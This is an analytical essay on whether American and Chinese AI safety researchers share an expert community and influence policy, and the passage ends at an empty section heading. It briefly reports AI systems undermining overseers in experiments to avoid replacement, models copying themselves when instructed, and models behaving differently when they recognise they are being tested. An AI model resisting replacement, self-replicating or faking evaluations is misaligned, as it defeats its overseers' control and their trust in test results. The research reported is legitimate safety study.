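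Researchers have reached a similar agreement in Singapore, whose government hosted meetings in April 2025 and May 2026 to draw up a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. The second meeting drew more than a hundred participants from thirteen countries. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group in China, so industry was much better represented than it had been at IDAIS. No contributor is listed as working for DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI or the US government.

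The contributors accepted that today's systems cannot yet cause a full loss of control, and that some have undermined their overseers in experiments, for instance to avoid being replaced. They described the study of this risk as closer to prediction than to an established empirical science, and did not try to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

They could agree on research without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, because research costs much less than delaying a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as delaying a new model by six months, and that the delay would remove a tenth of the danger. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe and the delay costs 1, its expected benefit is 0.1 × 1,000 × *p*, or 100*p*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1 percent. Now suppose a research programme costs a hundredth as much as the delay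 and removes a hundredth of the danger. Its expected benefit is 10*p* and its cost is 0.01, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1 percent. A researcher who puts *p* at 0.5 percent and one who puts it at 5 percent would both sign a list of research topics, but only the second would want to delay the model.

The drafting in Singapore also favoured agreement. A small team wrote a text based partly on the International AI Safety Report, then revised it over several rounds of comments to keep what most participants accepted. Eight of the fourteen steering committee members had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. The three sets of documents are weaker evidence together than they seem, because many of the same people shaped all of them.

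Surveys avoid this problem by asking researchers separately, but few compare the two countries. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 28 years among researchers with first degrees from China and 76 years among those with first degrees from the United States. Researchers have since shortened their forecasts a great deal, so the gap may have changed or closed. The median respondent also gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That question matters most here, but the study did not compare the Chinese and American answers to it.

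Haas did not require members of an epistemic community to agree on probabilities. The arms controllers agreed that missile defences made nuclear war more likely, but they did not agree on how likely it was. By that standard, American and Chinese safety researchers share a technical theory, since they identify the same behaviours as dangerous. It is less clear that they share a strategic theory, because the Singapore participants left policy out of their discussions, and the IDAIS statements, which do cover policy, represent the views of far fewer people.

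### Shared standards of evidence

Safety researchers in both countries test their ideas by experimenting on AI models, often the same ones. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a model from Meta had made working copies of itself in half of its trials, and one from Alibaba in nine out of ten. Anyone could download both models and repeat the experiment. But the researchers had given the models the tools and told them to copy themselves, so the result did not show that the models would do this without being told to. It also did not show that a copy could survive attempts to delete it.

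The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing extreme risks in July 2025, along with a technical report on tests of eighteen models. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning levels for self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI says it resembles the safety frameworks developers use elsewhere. An American evaluator could read the test results and argue about them without learning a different way of thinking.

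Researchers in both countries have also found the same fault in their methods. Apollo Research, a British organisation, tested one of Anthropic's Claude models and found that the results could not be trusted as evidence of its real behaviour, because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Chinese researchers have studied the same problem under the name "evaluation faking". This is encouraging by Haas's standard, because an interest group would have less reason to publicise weaknesses in evidence that supports its cause.

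The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese paper on AI *anquan* may be about a system that deceives its makers or about one that hackers have broken into. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, which run an unofficial dialogue on AI, published a glossary in 2024 to reduce such confusion. The Singapore participants also attached a glossary to their 2026 text and warned that other authors define the same words differently. A glossary can prevent misunderstandings about loss of control, but researchers may then find that they disagree about it.

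American and Chinese researchers do best on the test of shared understanding, but they pass it only for individual behaviours. They broadly agree on how to find out whether a model can copy itself or deceive a tester, but they have no agreed way to combine the results to judge how close anyone is to losing control.

### A common policy aim

The signatories' stated aims have been fairly steady. They asked for some form of testing before release in every statement, and for red lines in the first four. But they have given up some ambitions. In the first two statements they demanded that a third of research spending go to safety. In Venice they asked only for safety funding that would grow to "a significant fraction" of research spending, and in London they named no share.

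A policy enterprise in Haas's sense also requires members to press their own governments. The organisers say that participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, and that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. The officials' enthusiasm may have been politeness to distinguished visitors.

American researchers can campaign more openly, and support in the United States extends well beyond the people who attend IDAIS. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed the appeal "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

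Models that anyone can download are a harder test of the common aim. In London the signatories wrote that delaying release was especially important for these models, because nobody can recall them. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and Chinese companies have built their international reputation on them. A Chinese scientist who pressed for such delays at home would be asking for a policy that hurts Chinese companies more than American ones. Chinese industry has so far promised less. Twenty-two companies had signed voluntary safety commitments by July 2025, and in the revised version they promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", a term it does not define.

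So far the signatories share a list of requests, but only some of them can campaign for it. That is less than a common enterprise, although the Cold War arms-control experts were a loose group too.

### What co-authors and official documents show

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, counted the AI safety papers that researchers in the United States wrote with authors in other countries. They found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country with the most co-authors on these papers and had stayed first since. Most AI safety papers by researchers in the United States, though, had no foreign authors.

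The count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it ends before the first IDAIS meeting. It also doesn't measure what the researchers believe. Two people can write a paper on how altered images fool a computer, a standard AI safety problem, even if neither has a view on loss of control. Some coauthors may be a professor and a former student who has returned to China. A paper with authors in several foreign countries is counted once for each country, which makes joint work look a little more common than it is. The study is good evidence that researchers in the two countries work together and can judge each other's results, but weak evidence that they understand the problem in the same way.

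Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared American and Chinese positions in 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of the researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for companies to tell users how their systems work.

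The researchers did not calculate how often different readers would have marked a passage the same way, so it is hard to know how far the result depends on their judgement. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, and the American company documents came from only three developers. One of the most important American texts was Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The comparison therefore describes official positions in early 2024, and the American position changed within a year. It cannot show what AI safety researchers thought, and a shared wish for transparency is very different from a shared theory of how people might lose control of AI.

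Several of the people who measured cooperation also take part in it. Saad Siddiqui, who worked on both studies, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and Bengio co-wrote the study by Bucknall and colleagues. It would help if people with no stake in the dialogues repeated the counts, though this overlap does not make the counts wrong.

### A community, or a few eminent names

On a hopeful reading of this record, researchers cooperated more even as cooperation on policy stalled. Americans write more safety papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other country, and major companies from both countries helped write the 2026 Singapore priorities. Meanwhile, the two presidents ended their September 2026 summit without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. If Haas was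 right that a crisis makes leaders turn to experts, the researchers could already be useful to governments that are not yet listening, as those who proposed a hotline before the Cuban crisis were.

The claim of growth is the weak point. The count of joint papers stops in 2022, so it doesn't show what happened to joint research after relations over AI worsened. The Singapore meetings are better evidence, but people can attend the same conference without doing research together.

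Sceptics answer that a few eminent signatories are not a community. Only one in ten of the people who signed any of the first four IDAIS statements signed all four, and some signatories, like the former Irish president Mary Robinson, are not researchers. Haas's warning about long petitions applies too. Many leading researchers also reject the diagnosis. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has for years dismissed the idea that current kinds of AI threaten humanity. Song-Chun Zhu, who left Los Angeles to direct an AI institute in Beijing, thinks large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, which would make losing control of them a less urgent worry. Models have become far more capable since both men first took these positions, which weakens the argument that the models are too limited to be dangerous but does not prove that they will escape human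 control.

The sceptics are right about the signatures, but they expect too much agreement when they point to dissent. Keynesians were an epistemic community even though other economists thought they were wrong, and the arms controllers also had eminent opponents in their own field. Disagreement inside the group would matter more, and the signatories have hidden some of it by not saying how likely a catastrophe is or who should control AI systems.

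American and Chinese AI safety researchers look more like two national groups linked by a few people than a single community, which is also closer to what Adler described. Many of the ideas in the Shanghai framework, such as testing for dangerous abilities and setting thresholds in advance, first appeared in the published policies of Western companies. Chinese researchers adapted them and added their own experiments. But unlike the American arms controllers, who had won over McNamara, American AI safety researchers have no comparable supporter.

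If the ideas are spreading in China as they once did in Moscow, people outside the IDAIS circle should begin to repeat them. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At the World AI Conference that July, he warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. Concordia AI, which follows such speeches closely, knew of no earlier public remarks by him on the subject. He had signed none of the IDAIS statements by then, and nobody has yet traced where he got the idea.

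## Whether rivals can exchange safety knowledge without losing ground

Ideas about loss of control can spread in China only if somebody passes them on, and the American and Chinese governments increasingly regard such exchanges as possible leaks. The arms controllers had an easier time because they could make their case without revealing secrets. At Udaipur, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave the Soviet delegation a paper arguing against missile defence, which could benefit the United States only if the Soviets accepted the argument. Washington kept many secrets about radars and warheads, but a Soviet physicist could follow the argument without them.

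AI safety researchers find it harder than Cold War arms-control experts did to explain their reasoning without revealing secrets. An American who explains how to tell whether a model has a hidden ability may also be explaining how to bring that ability out. If the US government forbids the explanation, Chinese researchers can still learn that Americans worry about hidden abilities, but they cannot judge the evidence, which they must be able to do to meet Haas's test of shared standards.

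### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research rivals could share with the least danger. They named four risks. Joint work might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, because some safety methods also make models more useful. It might help the rival more than the country doing the sharing. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers want to protect. A dishonest partner might also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

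They applied these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | A danger in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A government may shape the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared research computer | A partner may use it to develop something harmful |
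| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack | The testing methods may help improve the model |

Bucknall and colleagues rated verification and protocols most favourably, but they did not advise against the other two areas. They noted that some shared infrastructure, such as general software for running tests, carries little risk. They argued for these judgements but did not measure the risks. They also left the specific benefits of cooperating in each area for later work, so a topic can do well in their assessment even if the two sides would gain little from discussing it.

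Protocols do well largely because they record what both sides already know. Diffusion in Adler's account requires more, since the Soviets had to learn something new. But a written protocol can still turn a belief that each side holds privately into common knowledge, such as the belief that developers should report any model that copies itself without permission.

Governments can also manipulate protocols. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China, after largely pushing those standards through an international body themselves. The researchers regard such cases as exceptions.

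### Counting chips

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming or refuting an existing claim. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model was trained on, whereas a verifier would be given a model and a dataset and asked whether the model was trained on that data.

The computing power used to train a model is a favourable case, because an inspector could put an upper limit on it without seeing the model, the data or the code. Suppose a Chinese company says it trained a model with about 10^25 operations. It had 10,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40 percent of capacity for thirty days, which comes to about 10^25. An inspector who confirmed the number of chips, their speed and the thirty days would know that the total could not have exceeded 2.6 × 10^25, even if every chip had run at full capacity.

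Developing this check together would probably not make anyone's models more capable, because the check only confirms a number the company already knows. The two sides can also limit what a rival learns by agreeing beforehand on what the inspector may look at. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, carrying certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. The treaty's careful technical design did not protect it from politics, and the United States and Russia have both since left.

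The danger to other secrets is more serious. An inspector counting chips may notice how the company guards the building, and engineers who design a monitoring device for a chip may need to know a good deal about the chip. Some proposed devices would work with any chip, which would reduce the second risk.

A partner who helped design the check could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This would probably catch many flaws, but a government that found one might value it more than the reward.

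Some kinds of verification are less safe. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about. Methods for checking computing power were still at an early stage in 2025.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

An evaluation of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is much harder to share without losing ground. A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best, so they look for the prompts, tools and other methods that bring out its strongest performance, a process called elicitation. One early technique was to tell a language model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A tester who shares a better technique may therefore help the rival make its own models more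 capable.

A test for a dangerous capability can also help a developer build it. A developer who wants a model that attacks computer networks can use the score to see whether each change has brought it closer. To write realistic tasks, testers may need their government's knowledge of real networks or, for a biological weapons test, of which steps defeat most people who try to make one. Sharing the tasks could reveal that knowledge. If the two sides run the tests together, each may also need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, which a dishonest partner could tamper with.

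Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing other subjects. They could test whether models produce false or biased content, or study how test questions leaked into training data raise a model's score. Early experiments also suggest that one side can run a test without revealing the questions to the other. But a shared theory of loss of control has to cover the dangerous abilities. Researchers in Shanghai and San Francisco may therefore find it easiest to discuss the evaluations that matter least to that theory, at least when the results are not already public.

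### Better brakes and faster driving

RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues for more caution. It compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously", and warns that technical cooperation could strengthen China. It does not oppose contact with Chinese experts, but recommends that Americans keep to subjects such as managing risk, defining red lines and reporting incidents.

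Developers often train models with human feedback, rewarding the answers that people rate highly. An American company can use this method to make a model respect free speech, and a Chinese company can use it to make one repeat Communist Party doctrine. RAND also points to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers pursue it mainly to show that a system is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is particularly valuable to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting advanced chips.

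These examples show that safety research can have military and commercial uses. They give less reason to avoid exchanges now, because researchers published the basic method of training on human feedback in 2017 and Chinese companies have used it for years. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of what Americans know, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

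In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, is more open to sharing safety knowledge. He agrees that a test for a dangerous ability can be close to a recipe for building it, but he would weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. If it would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Where the details are too risky to share, the two sides could talk about their general approach to testing.

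Sheehan's figures are only an illustration, but they leave out the effect that the comparison with brakes describes. Suppose 25 percent safer means a quarter fewer accidents per use. If the improvement persuades people to use the system a third more often, the number of accidents returns to its original level, because three-quarters of four-thirds is one. If they use it 50 percent more often, there will be 12.5 percent more accidents than before. A 2 percent gain in capability would hardly increase use that much, but a gain in reliability might, because generals and hospital managers are more willing to rely on a system that seldom fails.

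The effect of sharing safety knowledge therefore depends on what is holding the rival back. If Chinese commanders keep AI out of weapons because they do not trust it, a safer model may remove their main objection. If competition with the United States is already pushing them to use whatever they have, safer models would only reduce accidents. Neither commentary has evidence about which is closer to the truth, and outsiders may find it hard to get.

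Moving to general subjects gives away less, but it also makes it harder to judge what the other side understands. Sheehan does not expect Americans to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but he thinks Americans can judge from a long conversation whether the other side has really worked on the problem. Brennan judged Artsimovich this way in 1962, by watching him work through an argument about mobile missiles. A general conversation provides weaker evidence because it is easier to recite a general approach to testing than to answer detailed questions about it.

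Both commentaries also say that Americans have something to learn from China. RAND notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still only discussing. Sheehan adds that Americans could learn from China's experience registering and testing models, though he thinks much of the Chinese system conflicts with American values. These exchanges would be fairly safe and quite useful, but they would be more about how to run a regulator than about how people might lose control of AI.

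### Locks on nuclear weapons

People who want to share safety technology with China often cite permissive action links, locks that prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without a code. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. RAND also says the United States shared the technology, and uses the case both to support contact with rivals and to warn about its dangers.

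The United States first developed the locks to secure its own nuclear weapons in Europe. Some were stationed with allied forces, and officials worried that somebody might seize one or fire it without the president's permission. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records that he chose one of several alternatives in a memorandum that Jerome Wiesner had sent him eight days earlier. Kennedy's choice is a clear example of political selection, since Wiesner was a leading arms controller.

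That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks at an arms-control symposium in Michigan, in a speech he meant Soviet officials to notice. They could learn from it that the locks existed and why the Americans thought them worth the money. An engineer could not have built one from the speech, and the designs remained secret. On this evidence, "basic designs" overstates what the Americans shared.

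The idea was probably the valuable part, because Soviet engineers knew how to make locks and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear a disobedient officer. The Soviet Union later fitted locks to its weapons, but it is hard to say how much McNaughton influenced that decision. The Americans risked little, because early locks were simple and describing their purpose revealed nothing about how to build a bomb. Designers later built the locks deeper into the warhead, which made them harder to discuss without also discussing the warhead.

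RAND concludes that earlier contact between experts made the Soviet case succeed, and that a lack of contact hindered efforts with China and Pakistan. But a government can publicise a speech without knowing anyone on the other side. Contact would have mattered more if the Americans had tried to explain how a particular lock worked. Contact was also not enough with China. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had turned down a Chinese request for the technology, although American and Chinese weapons scientists had known one another for years.

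After the attacks of September 2001, the George W. Bush administration considered giving the locks to Pakistan because it feared terrorists might steal Pakistan's weapons. According to RAND, American officials worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an unauthorised launch is 0.1 percent if Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, 1 percent if it keeps them ready to fire without locks, and 0.3 percent if it keeps them ready with locks. Locks would make ready weapons much safer, but if Pakistan had been storing its warheads separately for fear of accidents and put them on missiles once it had the locks, the chance of an unauthorised launch would triple from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

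There were other obstacles to the transfer. According to the *Times* article, administration lawyers thought it might break the law, since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials, who would have received the American locks, suspected that they might contain a secret switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons. Bucknall and colleagues worry about the same kind of backdoor. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on training and on equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles.

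The history therefore supports a narrower kind of exchange than either side suggests. The Americans told the Soviets about a danger and a remedy, but left them to build the remedy themselves. This avoided both the legal problem and the suspicion of a hidden switch, but it could work only for a remedy the Soviets were able to build.

### What governments and companies now allow

Governments may not permit an exchange even when its technical risk is low. Ten years ago China and the United States opened a centre outside Beijing for work on nuclear security, which includes keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. Few subjects offer a rival less military advantage. Yet when the American nonprofit NTI helped hold unofficial talks there in July 2026, it reported that competition between the two countries had "derailed official engagement" on the subject.

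In AI, American restrictions began with chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls by using data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

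*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives that amount as 12 million points on an official scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If operators have linked data centres to work as one, they must add up the chips in all of them. Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have ninety days to get a licence.

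The rule does not stop an American from explaining an experiment to a Chinese colleague, and American export controls generally exempt published research. It would be a serious obstacle to the shared research computer that Bucknall and colleagues discuss if Chinese companies were to use much of that computer. It may also leave safety teams at those companies with fewer chips for experiments on large models. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the rule loosens earlier controls in one respect by removing a separate export category for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Biden administration created the category in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the earlier rule that contained it.

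Disputes over copying affect researchers more directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do the same. Safety researchers also need to ask a model many questions and keep the answers, which can look like distillation to the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, although outside researchers could have used it to look for signs of deception.

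Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, shows how quickly a company can change what it publishes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers had found with one of its models. One badly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Chinese cryptographers could study the work without gaining a way to break into anything.

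Anthropic and OpenAI handled more serious findings differently. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December 2026, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

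The companies also wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a reason to continue the research, but not to publish the results immediately. A delay of a few months would give banks and governments time to replace weak methods, which is a more definite reason to wait than the general argument about keeping a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to newer methods in the first half of 2027.

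Like McNaughton in 1962, the companies announced a danger and a remedy but kept the details secret. A cryptographer in Beijing can learn from the statement that the weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the newer standards chosen by an American government agency, but she cannot check either claim. Soviet officers could judge for themselves whether a lock was a good idea, whereas Chinese officials would have to trust two American companies that had consulted their government about what to say.

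## Whether Washington and Beijing act on what the researchers agree

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Chinese officials who doubt an American company's account of its own models may soon be able to question the American government directly. Experts had asked for both the talks and the line beforehand, as Adler's theory would predict. But governments acting for their own reasons could have produced the same sequence, so for each official step we need to ask whether experts had proposed it earlier, whether they had a channel to officials, whether the officials credit them, and whether another cause explains it equally well.

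| Date | Place | What the two governments did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | Signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, with 26 other countries and the European Union |
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Agreed to hold official talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Met once, without an agreement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
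| May 2026 | Beijing | Agreed in principle to resume AI talks |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | Agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident line |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Agreed, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI |

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to the researchers' view. The governments that signed it warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and of unintended problems in controlling them. Experts had issued similar warnings before the summit. In May 2023 Chinese and Western scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the first IDAIS statement followed in October. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers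 Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that Britain chose the summit's subject and invited China despite considerable controversy. China had launched its own AI governance initiative a few weeks earlier. A government that wanted a say in the rules had reason to sign a non-binding declaration whether or not it feared losing control of AI.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside and agreed to open official talks. The news report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) states that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced at Woodside that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI. But four people who attended the Geneva talks the following May said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. In public, the two governments complained about other things. PBS's *In first AI dialogue,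 US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Americans had raised China's "misuse of AI" and that the Chinese had objected to American "restrictions and pressure".

Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in Barack Obama's White House, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, since the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame mismatched delegations, with political officials facing technical ones. If they are right, the Chinese side's dismissal of runaway AI may show only that the wrong officials attended.

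Chinese scientists had signed the IDAIS red lines in Beijing two months earlier and presented them to senior officials. The delegation either had not heard the scientists' view or was not persuaded by it. In Adler's terms, some Chinese experts held the idea, but their government had not selected it.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the nuclear pledge

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* gives some of the credit for the Geneva talks to an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. According to Hass and Kahl's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), teams of specialists in technology and national security had met regularly in neutral countries since 2019, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The meetings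 continued through two American administrations and a pandemic.

These experts had channels to officials. Fu Ying, who leads the Tsinghua centre, is a former vice foreign minister, and Colin Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon until 2023. These connections also make it harder to tell where an idea came from, because a former official may propose something that colleagues still in government have told him they want to do.

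The participants claim little influence on government decisions. In the Brookings podcast, Hass and David Edelman, another former White House official, looked back on seven years of meetings. Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, because the two governments did not trust each other. He thought it was valuable because it explored ideas that officials had no time to develop and could freely disown. Neither man credited it with a particular decision. People who run a dialogue on foundation money have reason to advertise its successes, so their restraint is some evidence that there were few. But if governments value the talks because they can deny involvement, the participants may have to keep quiet about a success.

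The most likely example of the two governments acting on what researchers agree is the nuclear pledge, which Hass and Edelman did not mention. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for people to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Specialists had long warned against automating a launch. But the American government had already adopted the principle for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, so by November Biden did not need an expert to suggest it.

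Xi's agreement is harder to explain. In September 2024 China had declined to endorse a document on military AI that about sixty countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may have helped to change minds over the next two months, though neither president credited the dialogue when announcing the pledge. But Lima was also Xi's last meeting with Biden as president, and both governments probably wanted something to announce. The pledge also seems to have required China to give up very little, since there is no public sign that its leaders meant to let a machine launch missiles. On the public evidence, the governments' interests explain the pledge at least as well as the experts' influence does.

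The pledge also does not depend on any theory of how people might lose control of AI. It concerns leaders who choose to hand over a decision, whereas safety researchers worry about systems that resist correction. A president could keep the pledge and still order a launch because an AI system had misled him about an incoming attack.

### How Chinese advisers built an AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which experts helped to create, offers better evidence of their influence in Beijing. It made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Singer and colleagues pieced together its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

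The people behind it had worked on the subject for years. In 2019 Fu Ying led the drafting of a set of principles, one of which was that AI should be controllable. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, published ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control. Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who helped found IDAIS, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Chinese regulators, however, were then mostly concerned with keeping politically sensitive material out of AI systems' output.

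Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, which gave these advisers a model to copy. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark spoke on a panel in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists responded that they would like a Chinese institute. The next month the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups then competed to become the national institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the national one. In September Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations describing a Chinese research network as roughly equivalent to a safety institute.

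Months passed without an official announcement. In January 2025 France and India announced institutes made up of existing organisations, as Canada had done. CnAISDA took the same form. It brought together Tsinghua and other universities, state-backed laboratories, and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the party did not have to choose one of them over the others.

This history fits Adler's account better than any of the diplomatic steps do. Chinese experts took up an idea from abroad and argued for it at home before the leadership endorsed anything like it. Several of them then became the new body's leading figures. Singer and colleagues call the result a significant victory for these "policy entrepreneurs" and an example of how ideas can spread between political systems without a formal international body.

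But Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to join international discussions. The association represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, and it has no authority over Chinese companies. Even the party's goal of July 2024 was ambiguous, because the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Chinese leaders needed somebody to send to meetings of safety institutes, much as the Polish health ministry had needed help complying with a European directive. They could rely on experts who worried about catastrophe without sharing that worry themselves.

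CnAISDA may still matter later. Several of its member organisations test models for dangerous abilities, so the association would already have experience if the government gave it that work. Its leaders also have a better claim to be heard in Beijing than they had as individual professors.

### The American institute and the president

American safety researchers had gone further by 2024. Their government had an institute whose own staff tested new models for skills useful in cyberattacks and making biological weapons. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Singer and colleagues listed doubts about the center's future among the obstacles to working with CnAISDA.

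Risse and Evangelista would have expected this, since in an open political system the next president can undo what experts have gained. Adler and Haas thought that governments cannot easily go back once they have built institutions around an idea, so they would find it harder to explain. They could reply that the centre still exists, and that arms control took much longer than two years to become routine.

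Donald Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 suggested that researchers had not convinced him. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His government agreed to the incident line eleven days later. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

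### The incident line

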